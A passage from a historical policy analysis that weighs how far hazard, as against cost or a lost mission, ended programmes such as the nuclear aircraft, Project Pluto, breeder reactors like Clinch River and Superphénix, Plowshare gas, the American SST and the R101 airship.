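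Some later accounts give more weight to danger. Scientific American's *Resuscitating the Atomic Airplane* mentions public concern about reactors flying overhead, alongside better conventional aircraft and the expense. The National Interest's *The Dream of Nuclear Powered Aircraft Was More Like a Flying Chernobyl* cites worries about accidents and doubts about the future of manned bombers. Both are probably right that people were worried, but neither shows that the worry changed the decision, and according to the official record the programme continued after its most serious safety ruling.

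The crash risk might still have become decisive later. The Air Force's next proposed aircraft after the WS-125A, CAMAL, would stay in the air continuously as a missile launcher, and so would have to fly in peacetime. If the committee's rule for test flights had also applied to operational aircraft, CAMAL could not have flown over the United States without a reactor that would survive a crash. The programme never got far enough for anyone to decide whether the rule would apply.

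### An aircraft in search of a purpose

The nuclear aircraft programme changed emphasis eight times between April 1952 and March 1961. It was at different times a flight demonstration, a supersonic bomber, a reactor experiment with no plans to fly, and a missile launcher. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson stopped the early test flights in 1953. According to Waid's *History in Two*, he did so because he thought such flights were worthless unless the aircraft was the prototype of a real weapon. Gasser repeats hearsay from colleagues that opponents in the Pentagon had pushed Wilson into the decision.

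After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, members of Congress urged President Eisenhower to get a nuclear aircraft flying soon. He refused in February 1958, arguing that a demonstration flight would delay a useful aircraft.

By the summer of 1959, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told the Pentagon that a nuclear-powered aircraft had considerable potential and that flight tests should begin as soon as possible, but they could not establish a requirement for it or name a weapon that would use it. The Pentagon's research office judged that no reasonable programme could give the military anything dependable before about 1970, and that the engine nearest to flight would "just barely fly". It also warned that nobody could prove the aircraft useless, since nobody knew what the military would need in 1970. It concluded that the programme should work on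 better reactors and put off flying.

The Pentagon could also have funded a cheaper version. In 1958 the Navy proposed putting a nuclear engine into the Princess, a large British flying boat, and estimated that a nuclear flight test would take up to five years and about $200 million. A seaplane would also have suited the hazards committee, which wanted test flights over the ocean. The Navy never got a formal reply, and in December 1959 the Pentagon told it to end its development work, saying that two parallel programmes were not in the country's interest. The Navy's estimate may have been optimistic, and the flying boat would have been a demonstrator, not a weapon. Still, if price or crash risk had been the main obstacle, the Pentagon would probably have shown more interest in an aircraft that reduced both.

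In his last budget, in January 1961, Eisenhower cut funding for the nuclear aircraft programme to about half of what he had requested the year before, and called for work on only one of the engines without choosing which. He had therefore already begun to run the programme down when Kennedy cancelled it in March.

GE disputed both Kennedy's pessimism about a useful aircraft and his estimate of what a first flight would cost, according to a newspaper page reproduced in LA Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011). Two months earlier, the head of GE's nuclear aircraft department had told engineers that the engine would be ready as soon as there was an airframe for it. GE had an obvious interest in saying so, but the AEC's own scientific advisers had agreed in 1959 that the direct-cycle engine could fly an experimental aircraft. The Pentagon objected that such an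 aircraft would not be worth having, and did not really dispute that it could fly.

GE and its customer gave similar reasons for the cancellation. In its post-mortem, quoted by Stoffel, GE mainly blamed the lack of "a specific military requirement" for a slow, long-endurance aircraft. If GE had thought public fear was responsible, it might well have said so, since that would have reflected less badly on the product.

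GAO's report to Congress on the programme's management includes a long chronology but gives limited help on the motive for cancellation. GAO criticised unused buildings, late decisions and loose contracts, but did not examine the justification for the changes of objective. Mismanagement certainly added to the cost. Yet the Lexington group had forecast a cost of well over a billion dollars at the beginning, so the price cannot have been a surprise in 1961. The value of the aircraft had changed by then.

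### Project Pluto

Pluto had no crew, which removes the question of the shield. Its reactor was unshielded, and the danger fell on the people underneath.

In May 1964, engineers in Nevada successfully ran the Tory II-C, a reactor for a nuclear-powered missile, at full power for about five minutes, the limit of their compressed air supply. The AEC and the Air Force cancelled the project six weeks later. The next step would have been a flight test, and nobody had an easy answer for where to hold it. A test over land could have crashed the radioactive reactor into a town, and a test over the ocean would have left it on the seabed.

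The timing of Pluto's cancellation fits two explanations. The danger became a practical problem just as ground testing was complete, but by then ballistic missiles were also available. The United States had no intercontinental ballistic missiles in service when Pluto began in 1957, and by 1964 it had hundreds. They could reach their targets in about half an hour, where Pluto would have taken hours, and they did not spread radiation over allied countries on the way. Soviet defences could not stop them in any numbers.

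Even if Pluto had been harmless, it would have faced the same competition from ballistic missiles, and there is little reason to think the Air Force would have bought it. It is less certain whether a dangerous Pluto would have gone ahead if ballistic missiles had failed. The designers had known about the radiation since 1957, yet the government paid for seven years of work, which suggests that it would accept considerable danger for a weapon it needed. But paying for a test stand in the desert is much easier than approving flights. The 1963 treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests is not a strong alternative explanation, since it covered explosions and not reactors.

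### Burevestnik, a similar missile with a sponsor that wanted it

In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin revived much the same idea when he presented Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile of practically unlimited range. Russia already had plenty of ballistic missiles, the substitute that had made Pluto redundant, but it had come to doubt that they would always get past American defences. The United States had left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and had since built interceptors. Putin said Burevestnik could fly around them.

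On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of Rosatom, the Russian nuclear agency, and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. American officials said the Russians had been recovering a Burevestnik missile from the seabed after an earlier failed test. Russia did not confirm this and continued developing the missile. In October 2025 its chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, reported a flight of 14,000 kilometres lasting about fifteen hours, and Putin ordered preparations for deployment. The figures warrant some caution because they are Russian claims about a prestige weapon.

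The American and Russian missiles can be compared more closely than most programmes in this field, because both put a small reactor into a low-flying missile that nobody could test without some risk of contamination. The United States dropped its version after successful ground tests, and no one has linked that decision to a fatal accident. Russia kept its version despite failed flights and several deaths. The most obvious difference is that Russian leaders saw a task for the missile that their other weapons might not be able to perform.

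Pluto and Burevestnik differ in more than their perceived use. The Russian government may give less weight to harm than the American one did, and it faces much less pressure from the press, courts and neighbours. It also has a remote Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya. Burevestnik's engine is secret, so its exhaust may be cleaner than Pluto's would have been. Many Western analysts also doubt that the missile adds much to what Russia already has, but the decision depends on what Moscow believes. Two cases are too few to show how much of the difference comes from perceived use and how much from the political system. They do show that the danger of a flying reactor is not enough to make every state give it up.

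### Nuclear rockets

Rover and NERVA were technically successful. A nuclear rocket pumps liquid hydrogen through a reactor and expels the hot gas, which gives roughly twice the push per kilogram of propellant of the best chemical rockets. Engineers tested about twenty reactors in Nevada, and in 1969 they started and stopped a complete engine more than two dozen times.

The people running the nuclear rocket programme knew that it was dangerous. In January 1965 they deliberately destroyed a reactor by letting its power surge, to measure what an accident on the launch pad might spread. The programme continued for another eight years. The danger was also easier to manage than it was for an aircraft, because a rocket's reactor could stay off until it reached space, and an unused reactor contains very little radioactive waste.

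Once Washington had given up on Mars, no other mission needed the nuclear rocket engine. Congress had balked mainly at the cost of the expedition, so a cheaper engine would not have helped much, although a cheaper expedition might have.

Half a century later, NASA and DARPA revived the idea. In 2023 they agreed to fly a nuclear rocket called DRACO, with a launch planned by 2027, to show that spacecraft could move quickly between the Earth and the Moon. The project ended in 2025 without a flight. DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, said that launch prices had fallen steeply and that newer analysis had made the technology look less worthwhile. A nuclear engine mainly saves propellant, which matters less when a company like SpaceX can carry more of it into orbit cheaply.

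Hazard may have contributed to DRACO's cancellation by raising the cost of testing. In the 1960s engineers in Nevada released reactor exhaust directly into the air. A modern team would have to capture and clean it, which requires an expensive test stand. But McHenry attributed the cancellation to the engine's falling benefit, and cheap launches would have weakened the case for the engine even if it had been harmless.

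### Verdicts

| Programme | Deciding reason | Part played by hazard | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear aircraft | Lost mission: it offered too little over refuelled jets and missiles | Shielding made it heavier and slower; the crash risk restricted where it could fly | High that crash risk did not decide it; moderate on the effect of shielding |
| Project Pluto | Lost mission: ballistic missiles were already in service | Flight tests and routes over allies were serious objections | Moderate |
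| Rover and NERVA | Lost mission: no Mars expedition | Small | High |
| DRACO | A substitute: cheaper launches of ordinary propellant | Possibly some, through the cost of testing | Moderate, since it relies mainly on the sponsor's own account |

The conclusion about Pluto is the most open to revision. If a 1964 memorandum showed that the Air Force would have kept a clean version of the missile, hazard would be a deciding reason after all. If a similar document turned up for the aircraft, we would still need to explain why the Pentagon kept funding the work for two years after the AEC refused to provide a place to fly it.

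## When danger shows up as cost or a lost market

A breeder reactor competes with other power stations to sell electricity, so a safety measure that raises its price also weakens the case for building it. This makes it harder to separate hazard from cost in the breeder programmes than in the case of the nuclear aircraft, which had no customers for the danger to put off. By 2010 governments had spent more than $50 billion on breeders, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *History and status of fast breeder reactor programs worldwide* (2010), and none had produced a reactor that came close to competing with an ordinary one.

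### What breeders offered and what made them dangerous

Governments expected uranium to run short, and a breeder could in principle get a hundred times as much energy from a kilogram of it as an ordinary reactor. In 1974 the AEC predicted that the United States would have about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2008. Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel (2009), in *Fast Reactor Development in the United States*, point out that this would have supplied about four times the electricity the country used in 2008. In France the head of the atomic energy commission, André Giraud, forecast in 1976 that the world would have 540 commercial breeders by 2000. The price of uranium had just risen from $6 to $40 a pound in three years, so such forecasts seemed less strange then than they do now. GAO (1975) described the breeder as the United States' highest-priority energy programme.

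The sodium that cools a breeder becomes intensely radioactive as it passes through the core. Designers therefore add a second circuit of clean sodium between the reactor and the steam generators, so that a fire at the generators cannot spread radioactive metal. Only thin metal separates sodium from water in the steam generators, and leaks are common. Russia's BN-600 had 27 sodium leaks between 1980 and 1997, and 14 of them caused fires. Its designers had expected this, so they put the steam generators in separate bunkers and added a spare, which let the reactor keep running during repairs. Work inside the reactor vessel is also slow. Engineers first have to remove the fuel, drain the sodium and flush out the residue without causing an explosion, and this can take months or years.

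A rarer danger is a runaway chain reaction in the core. The chain reaction in an ordinary reactor stops if the reactor loses its water, but in a fast reactor it can speed up when sodium is lost, and a melting core could collapse into a shape that causes a small nuclear explosion. Cochran and colleagues report that experts still disagreed in 2010 about whether such an explosion could break open the containment building. In 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium in Fermi 1, a breeder near Detroit, and two of its 105 fuel assemblies melted, though nobody recorded contamination outside the containment.

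Breeder programmes also risk spreading nuclear weapons. They have to separate plutonium from used fuel, and separated plutonium is much easier to steal or turn into a bomb. India made its first nuclear explosion in 1974 with plutonium it had separated for its breeder programme. A sodium fire damages the owner's plant and soon appears in the accounts, but construction budgets don't include the risk of spreading nuclear weapons, so that risk could influence a sponsor only through politics.

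### Clinch River

The Clinch River plant in Tennessee would have been a 350-megawatt demonstration reactor, paid for jointly by the government and electricity companies. By the early 1980s it was the largest public-works project in the United States, according to *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (Sokolski, 2019). The official cost estimates, which GAO collected in several reports, rose throughout the project's life.

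| Date of estimate | Total cost | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | $699 million | 1979 |
| 1977 | About $2 billion | Early 1984 |
| 1981 | $3.2 billion | February 1990 |
| September 1982 | $3.6 billion | 1989 |

President Jimmy Carter suspended the licensing of the Clinch River plant in 1977, mainly because of India's nuclear explosion. Washington also suspected that Brazil, Pakistan and South Korea, which had all ordered plants for separating plutonium, wanted the plutonium for weapons. But Carter always had other arguments too. GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979) lists three grounds: proliferation, a smaller need for commercial breeders, and the plant's obsolescence, small size and large cost. In his *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement on Action by the Senate*, kept by the American Presidency Project, Carter welcomed a committee vote that avoided an unnecessary rush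 to "a plutonium economy" and saved $1.5 billion.

Congress refused to give up the project. GAO advised senators in June 1977 that the energy agency had no legal authority to carry out Carter's plan. For the next four years, the project continued to design the plant and buy components, though nobody could build on the site. This "marching in place", as GAO (1981) called it, cost $15 million a month.

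President Reagan restarted the licensing in 1981, and the White House supported the plant from then on, but Congress began to turn against it. A House committee voted 22 to 18 that year to stop the money, and The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel kills funds for US breeder reactor* reported that conservatives there regarded the project as a costly boondoggle. In late 1982 the Senate voted 49 to 48 to restore funds that the House had removed. On 26 October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 against providing the $1.5 billion that the project's supporters wanted (Congressional Record, 1983).

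Money is the obvious explanation for the change of votes, since plutonium was no more dangerous in October 1983 than it had been ten months earlier. GAO's *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983) put the spending so far at $1.66 billion and the amount still needed at $2.5 billion, for a total of about $4.2 billion. When Congress authorised the plant, private sponsors and the government were supposed to pay nearly equal shares, but GAO's *Analysis of Studies on Alternative Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983) notes that the private contribution was fixed. By 1982 it covered only about a tenth of the total. Congress asked the administration to find more private money, but investors would apparently not pay for the reactor on its merits. The administration's plan relied on tax relief so generous that investors could earn up to 37 per cent from it alone,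 according to a summary of the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power's *Clinch River* (1983) hearing.

The opponents' motives varied. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* described a coalition of liberals, moderates and conservatives who called the plant unnecessary and too expensive. Unlikely alliances of this kind, which DeLeon had seen form to save a programme, could also form to end one. The conservatives were not afraid of reactors. The Heritage Foundation's *The Clinch River Folly* said that conservatives would keep backing the plant if cancelling it would really end nuclear power, but pointed to new uranium discoveries and growing cost overruns. Environmentalists objected to both the danger and the cost. The League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* warned of bombs and burning sodium before it turned to the budget.

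Cost explains why the majority changed between 1982 and 1983, but not every vote in it, so proliferation may still have mattered in 1983. The project would have received its money if nine of the 56 senators who opposed it had voted the other way, and quite possibly nine of them opposed it mainly because of the plutonium.

### Did the opposition make Clinch River expensive?

If Carter's objection raised the cost that later led to the plant's cancellation, then the hazard was an indirect cause of the cancellation. But he cannot have caused all of the increase, since the estimate had nearly tripled before he acted. That early rise was largely due to a poor first estimate, which GAO (1982) found was based on preliminary data and on the assumption that the reactor could replace the boiler of an existing coal-fired power station. The cost of a smaller test reactor at Hanford, which no president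 had tried to stop, also rose, from $87.5 million in 1967 to more than $1 billion by 1975, including indirect costs.

The increase from $2 billion to $3.2 billion between 1977 and 1981, however, coincided with a six-year slip in the expected start. In 1977 officials estimated that terminating the project and restarting it four months later would add $346 million if licensing could resume where it had stopped, and up to $1.3 billion if the plant had to move to a new site. GAO (1981) reported these agency figures without verifying later updates. Project officials said in 1982 that each month of delay added about $17 million. At that rate, six years of delay would add about $1.2 billion, which equals the whole increase.

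Most of this was probably inflation. About $1.65 billion of the 1977 estimate was still unspent. At the project's assumed inflation rate of 8 per cent a year, a six-year delay would add nearly $1 billion to that sum, while electricity and other prices rose too. The calculation is rough, since some spending continued and the 1977 figure already allowed for some inflation. By this estimate, the delay accounts for about a third of the total rise from $699 million to $4.2 billion, and for much less of it in real terms.

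The delay did more damage by leaving the money unspent. On the 1977 schedule, the plant would have been almost finished by October 1983, with little left to pay. Only the remaining cost should count in deciding whether to finish a plant, so Congress would probably have completed it. Instead, the senators faced a bill for another $2.5 billion at a time when uranium was cheap. If that is right, Carter's objection was one of the deciding reasons this plant never ran, although the vote that ended it was about money. The argument assumes that the 1977 schedule was realistic, but the project had already slipped about five years before Carter took office.

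The objection was probably not the main reason the United States abandoned breeders in general. Until late 1975 the AEC assumed that breeders would eventually cost no more to build than ordinary reactors. By 1977 officials expected them to cost 25 to 75 per cent more permanently, and uranium would have had to reach $450 to $1,350 a kilogram to make up the difference. In their 2009 history, Cochran and colleagues conclude that sodium and reactor safety were not the predominant reasons the programme ended. They give more weight to proliferation and to the growing belief that nobody would need breeders for decades. Thomas Cochran worked for an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, so he had no obvious interest in playing down the safety problems.

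The Department of Energy expected the Clinch River Breeder Reactor to earn more than $8 billion in net revenue over 25 years after its demonstration period. GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982) found that changing some of the assumptions turned this into a loss of about $2 billion. GAO added that cost and revenue should not dominate the decision, because the plant was a research project. That advice made sense only if the research would lead to another plant, and by 1983 the electricity companies had shown little wish to pay for one.

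### Kalkar

West Germany finished its demonstration breeder at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, in 1985 and never loaded it with fuel. Construction had begun in 1973 with Belgian and Dutch partners. The final cost was about DM 7 billion, several times the early estimates. Some of the increase came from safety requirements. The plant had to withstand an explosive collapse of the core, for instance, and the builders installed a cooled tray under the reactor to catch molten fuel.

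The state government of North Rhine-Westphalia had the power to license the plant. It had approved the construction stage by stage, but the Social Democrats who governed the state turned against the breeder and withheld the last permits. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 strengthened their opposition. The federal government under Helmut Kohl still wanted the plant, and its owners and sponsors spent roughly DM 100 million a year keeping it ready. In March 1991 the federal research minister, Heinz Riesenhuber, announced the end of the project and blamed the state government.

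Of the four breeders, Kalkar is in one respect the best evidence that states abandon technologies because of hazard. The construction money had already been spent, so the remaining cost was small compared with what Congress had faced at Clinch River. The obstacle was the authority's refusal to grant a licence on safety grounds. If the plant had posed no danger, it would almost certainly have started up.

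But Riesenhuber's explanation understated the federal government's own responsibility. In 1990 the Federal Constitutional Court had confirmed that the federal government could give the state binding instructions in such cases. If ministers and the electricity companies had believed that the country was about to run out of uranium, ministers would have had a strong reason to use that power, and the companies would have had a reason to keep paying. By 1991 neither group believed it. Kalkar stood idle for six years because of the hazard, and the lack of a need for breeders helps to explain why nobody forced it into service.

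### Superphénix

France built the only breeder reactor of full commercial size, and its government did not hesitate as the American one did. In July 1977 about 50,000 people demonstrated near the site at Creys-Malville. Police grenades killed a local teacher, Vital Michalon, and maimed two others. Three days later the industry minister said that construction would continue.

The estimated cost of Superphénix still rose, from about $400 million in 1974 to between $2 billion and $2.6 billion in 1981, according to GAO's 1981 report on the American programme, which used Department of Energy figures. That is at least as steep as the rise at Clinch River over a similar period. France had protests but no president trying to stop the work, which is another reason to doubt that Carter caused most of the American increase. The French overrun was smaller in constant francs, at 80 per cent.

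Superphénix first supplied electricity in January 1986 and produced its last in December 1996. Over its life it generated less than 7 per cent of what it could have produced at full power. A sodium leak in a fuel storage tank stopped it in May 1987, and engineers needed ten months to find another way of loading fuel. Approving the new method took another thirteen months. Air leaked into the sodium in 1990, and that December the roof of the turbine hall fell in under heavy snow, an accident unrelated to breeding plutonium. In May 1991 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the reactor's licence to restart after Swiss and French opponents challenged it. The government did not issue a new one until July 1994.

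Going by these dates, the reactor spent about 51 of its 132 months waiting for permission to run. This is only a rough measure of the delay caused by the safety process, because the operators also made repairs while they waited and were themselves to blame for some of the delay. The engineering company behind the reactor had laid off more than half its staff at the end of 1985, and many other experts left when it moved its remaining teams from Paris to Lyon. By the time of the 1987 leak, the specialist who managed the database for the leaking tank had also left.

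Cochran and colleagues cite a French Court of Auditors estimate that Superphénix cost 1.7 billion francs a year to run. In 1996, its best year, the reactor generated almost half of the electricity it ever produced. Cochran and colleagues value that electricity at about 0.27 francs per kilowatt-hour, which makes the year's output worth about 1.1 billion francs. Superphénix would have needed to run at about 60 per cent of capacity to cover its running costs, but in 1996 it ran at less than 40 per cent. An ordinary reactor runs at about 80 per cent. Superphénix was not worth operating because nobody could repair it quickly, but it might have been if its sodium coolant had been as easy to work with as water.

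The Conseil d'État annulled Superphénix's new licence in February 1997. In June an election brought the Socialists to power in coalition with the Greens, who had put closing the reactor first in their programme. The new prime minister, Lionel Jospin, told parliament that France would abandon it, and a committee of ministers confirmed the decision in February 1998. Jospin's industry secretary called the financial record unacceptable, and some senior managers at the state electricity company had long considered the reactor an expensive mistake.

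The same government kept France's ordinary reactors and Phénix, an older, smaller breeder that also used sodium and plutonium. France spent about €600 million upgrading Phénix between 1997 and 2003. So the government was not trying to rid the country of the hazard of breeders. It satisfied the Greens by closing the reactor that was losing the most money and that the industry was least willing to defend. Opposition to the hazard was probably necessary for Superphénix's closure in 1997, since the state had tolerated the losses for a decade, but closing a profitable Superphénix would have been a much larger concession.

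In 2019 France's atomic energy commission shelved a planned successor, the sodium-cooled reactor ASTRID, because it saw no need for such reactors before the second half of the century.

### Monju

In December 1995, several hundred kilograms of sodium leaked from a pipe and burned at Monju, Japan's prototype reactor, which had been connected to the grid for less than four months. Nobody was hurt and the sodium was not radioactive, but the operator then hid video footage of the damage, and the scandal did at least as much harm as the fire. A high court ruled the reactor's licence invalid in 2003, and the Supreme Court reinstated it in 2005. Monju restarted in May 2010. That August, a machine weighing more than three tonnes fell into the reactor vessel during refuelling work, and the reactor never ran again.

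After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan set up a stricter regulator, which found that the operator of the Monju reactor had failed to inspect thousands of components. In 2013 the regulator prohibited preparations for a restart, and in 2015 it told the government to find a more competent operator. Ministers could not find one, and in December 2016 they decided to decommission Monju, which had operated for about 250 days and cost more than ¥1 trillion. Officials estimated that a restart would take about eight years, and that restarting and operating the reactor would cost at least ¥540 billion.

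The stated reason for closing the plant was the cost of restarting it. Much of that cost came from the hazard, because new safety standards required expensive changes and the long shutdown had begun with a sodium fire. But a different operator might have repaired the plant and restarted it by 2000, so bad management deserves a large share of the blame. Without the hazard, bad management alone would have cost much less, because a gas-fired power station with thousands of overdue inspections would not stand idle for twenty years.

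Ministers gave up Monju but have so far kept the idea of breeders, and Japan still plans a demonstration fast reactor for the 2040s. One reason is that the government needs a future use for the plutonium it separates from ordinary used fuel. Cochran and colleagues thought in 2010 that this need was already keeping the programme alive while its funding fell and the promised date of commercial use moved further away.

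### Who still builds breeders

Russia, India and China were the main builders of fast reactors in 2026. Russia operates the BN-600 and the larger BN-800, and is building a reactor cooled by lead, which does not burn in air or water. India began building a 500-megawatt prototype at Kalpakkam in 2004 and was loading its fuel only in late 2025. China has built two 600-megawatt reactors at Xiapu in Fujian, and outside analysts believe the first began running in 2023.

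These governments want breeders for much the same reasons Western governments did in 1974. India has little uranium and for decades could not buy it freely abroad. China is adding ordinary reactors quickly and does not want to depend on imported fuel. Russia also hopes to use up plutonium and sell the technology.

Carter considered the plutonium from breeder reactors a hazard to the world, but some states that build the reactors may value it because they want more warheads. India has refused to put its Kalpakkam prototype under international inspection, and Cochran and colleagues calculate that it could make up to 140 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for more than twenty warheads. The American defence department suspects that China also intends to make plutonium for weapons, at Xiapu, which Beijing denies.

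The BN-600 also suggests that a sponsor willing to accept sodium fires can keep a reactor going despite them. It has run for more than forty years with a respectable output, largely because its operators kept it going through fires that would have closed a French or Japanese reactor for months. They did so partly through good engineering and partly by giving less weight to the harm, and outsiders don't have the figures to say how much either cost the Russians.

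### Gas that nobody would buy

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began Project Plowshare to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosions. Its scientists considered using them to dig harbours and a second Panama canal. The most commercial idea was to shatter deep rock to release natural gas, which the AEC tried with industrial partners in New Mexico in 1967 and in Colorado in 1969 and 1973.

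The first explosions released gas, but it contained radioactive hydrogen and krypton. AEC scientists calculated that burning it at home would add only a small fraction of the radiation people already received from natural sources. That did not persuade gas companies, which had to sell the gas to households, and none of it went into commercial pipelines. Colorado's voters amended the state constitution in 1974 to require a referendum before any further nuclear explosion, and the federal government ended the programme in 1977.

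Plowshare gas had no market because of the hazard, or at least the fear of it. But clean gas might not have saved the scheme. In the 1973 test, three bombs exploded in one well and the broken zones failed to join up as planned, so the well produced far less than the engineers had hoped. The government and its partners had spent about $82 million on the gas experiments, and a contemporary estimate was that 25 years of production would return no more than 40 per cent of that. If that estimate was sound, the hazard and the poor yield were each enough on their own to end the gas project.

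### The American supersonic airliner

In 1982 the Heritage Foundation tried to discredit the Clinch River plant by comparing it to the supersonic transport (SST) in the subtitle of its paper *Clinch River*. The comparison was meant to suggest waste, but the SST also lost sales because of danger, or something close to it. President Kennedy launched the project in 1963, and Boeing won the contract to build an airliner that would fly at nearly three times the speed of sound. The government paid most of the development cost.

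An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a pressure wave, which people on the ground hear as a boom along the whole route. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military jets make about eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for six months. Roughly a quarter of the residents told interviewers that they could not learn to live with the booms, and thousands complained of cracked plaster and broken windows. In 1970 the FAA proposed to ban civil supersonic flight over land. Government forecasts from the late 1960s suggested that Boeing could sell about 1,200 supersonic aircraft without such a ban, but only about 500 with one.

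The sonic boom had thus removed more than half the expected market before Congress voted. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding, after the government had spent around $1 billion. Opponents also complained of airport noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere, and many disliked paying for an airliner that private investors would not finance.

A quiet SST would have had better prospects in 1971, and it would have survived the vote if three senators had changed sides. But it is doubtful that it would have made money. Concorde, the smaller British and French rival, had the same trouble with sonic booms, but it also burned so much fuel per passenger that Pan American and TWA gave up their options in 1973, before the oil crisis. Boeing's aircraft would have been heavier and faster. The boom may well have decided the vote, but fuel and finance would probably have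 stopped the SST within a few years. The evidence about fuel and finance is weaker because it comes from Concorde.

### How much of the cost was the price of safety?

The figures allow a rough estimate of whether a harmless breeder could compete with an ordinary reactor. Cochran and colleagues estimate that a breeder would cost at least $1,000 more per kilowatt to build, even in series production. That adds about 1.3 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. The uranium in a kilowatt-hour of ordinary nuclear electricity cost about 0.3 cents at $130 a kilogram, a price the market had rarely exceeded. Even if breeding saved the whole 0.3 cents and had no other costs, a harmless breeder would break even only if safety measures accounted for more than three-quarters of the additional construction cost.

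Breeding has other costs, chiefly for separating the plutonium and making it into new fuel. According to a calculation in the same report, even if the extra cost of construction fell by four-fifths, to $200 per kilowatt, uranium would have to cost $340 a kilogram for the breeder to compete. This suggests that cheap uranium would have kept commercial breeders uncompetitive in the West even if sodium had been no more hazardous than water.

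This is less certain than it looks, for two reasons. Reprocessing is expensive partly because used fuel is so radioactive that machines have to handle it behind thick walls, and no one has estimated what it would cost without that problem. Uranium also stayed cheap partly because the world built only about a tenth of the nuclear capacity that planners had expected in the early 1970s, in part because people feared ordinary reactors. With ten times as many reactors, demand in 2007 would have been around 670,000 tonnes a year, and the known reserves of 5.5 million tonnes would have lasted about eight years. Geologists think at least 50 million tonnes remain to be found at a similar price, enough for some 75 years at that rate, so miners could probably have kept up. Even so, the 1974 planners' case would have been stronger than it seems now.

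The individual plants are harder to judge. GAO's 1982 breakdown of the Clinch River estimate has separate lines for the steam supply system, construction, fuel and overheads, but safety costs are spread across all of them. Nobody can separate them now, because engineers never designed a version of the plant without the intermediate sodium circuit and the containment to compare the cost. The years that Kalkar and Monju stood idle cost a great deal, and the operators, the courts and the licensing authorities would each divide that cost differently.

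## Accidents that ended programmes: airships and the Space Shuttle

The sodium leak at Monju injured nobody, but other programmes ended after accidents that killed dozens of people and stayed in the newspapers for weeks. These accidents may only have prompted decisions that had other causes, though many people would cite them first as evidence that danger can stop a technology.

Three facts help to show whether an accident was the deciding reason for ending a programme or only the trigger. If the sponsor had carried on after an earlier accident of the same kind, something besides the danger has probably changed since. If a substitute had appeared, the sponsor gave up little by stopping. If a government planned years of further flights in a machine, it did not regard the machine as intolerably dangerous. These facts are not conclusive, because a second accident is also new evidence of the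 hazard, showing that the repairs made after the first were not enough.

| Accident | Deaths | Earlier fatal loss | Substitute at the time | What the sponsor did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R101, Britain, 1930 | 48 | R38, 1921 | Aeroplanes to India in short stages; none across the Atlantic | Stopped building airships; scrapped the sister ship 13 months later |
| Akron, US Navy, 1933 | 73 | Shenandoah, 1925 | Flying boats of limited range | Flew the sister ship Macon 17 days later |
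| Macon, US Navy, 1935 | 2 | Akron, 1933 | Much better flying boats, close to service | Built no more large rigid airships |
| Hindenburg, Germany, 1937 | 36 | None among paying passengers | Ocean liners; passenger flying boats from 1939 | Stopped carrying passengers; flew one more airship until 1939 |
| Challenger, United States, 1986 | 7 | None in flight | Rockets for satellites, nothing for crews | Flew 88 more times, counting Columbia's last flight |
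| Columbia, United States, 2003 | 7 | Challenger, 1986 | Russia's Soyuz, for crews only | Flew 22 more times |

### R101 and its sister ship

A rigid airship has a metal frame around bags of lighter-than-air gas. In 1924 the British government decided to build two of them to carry passengers and mail to India, Canada and other parts of the Empire. Aeroplanes were a poor alternative because they could then fly only 300 to 500 miles at a stretch, and only by day (Davison, 2015, *The R.101 story*). The Air Ministry built R101 itself, and a subsidiary of Vickers built R100. Sir Samuel Hoare, then the air minister, told the Empire's prime ministers in 1926 that with two ships, the accidental failure of one need not end the programme.

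Both ships were late, over budget and short of lift, but R100 flew to Montreal and back in the summer of 1930. On 5 October R101 crashed near Beauvais in northern France on its way to Karachi, killing 48 of the 54 people on board, including Lord Thomson, Hoare's successor and the scheme's strongest supporter. The impact was fairly mild. One witness describes it as a "crunch" in an extract from the inquiry's report, printed in The National Archives' *R101 airship disaster*. But the ship burst into flames at once, and if the gas had not been hydrogen, most of those on board might well have survived.

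The government grounded R100 and waited for the inquiry. In May 1931 the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, announced a compromise, recorded in Hansard's *Statement by the Prime Minister*. There would be no new ships and no long-distance flights, but the Air Ministry would repair R100 and use it for experiments, at up to £140,000 a year. He rejected the advice of the Economy Committee, which was looking for savings across the government, to scrap the ship and keep little more than a records office for £20,000 a year.

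Four months later Britain was in a financial crisis, and MacDonald was leading a coalition that had to find £70 million in spending cuts. He told the Commons that the government would give up R100 after all, which would save £110,000 a year (Hansard, 1931). That November the ministry sold the ship for scrap. It had cost £363,000 to build, according to a ministerial answer (Hansard, 1931).

Sir Philip Sassoon, the junior air minister, insisted in 1932 that the decision was "entirely due to the financial stringency". He argued in the debate, published in Hansard as *Airship development*, that the government would have scrapped the ship immediately after the disaster if that had been the reason. He was probably right about R100. Ministers already knew everything the inquiry had found when they chose to keep the ship, and only the financial crisis intervened before they reversed that choice.

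His argument is much weaker for the passenger scheme, which MacDonald had already given up in May. Before the crash, the Air Ministry had been planning a larger ship, R102, and regular services to Karachi and Montreal. Wellwood Johnston, the MP who opened the 1932 debate, pointed out that the disaster had shaped the May policy more than the need to save money had. He thought neither alone would have led to such a large retreat.

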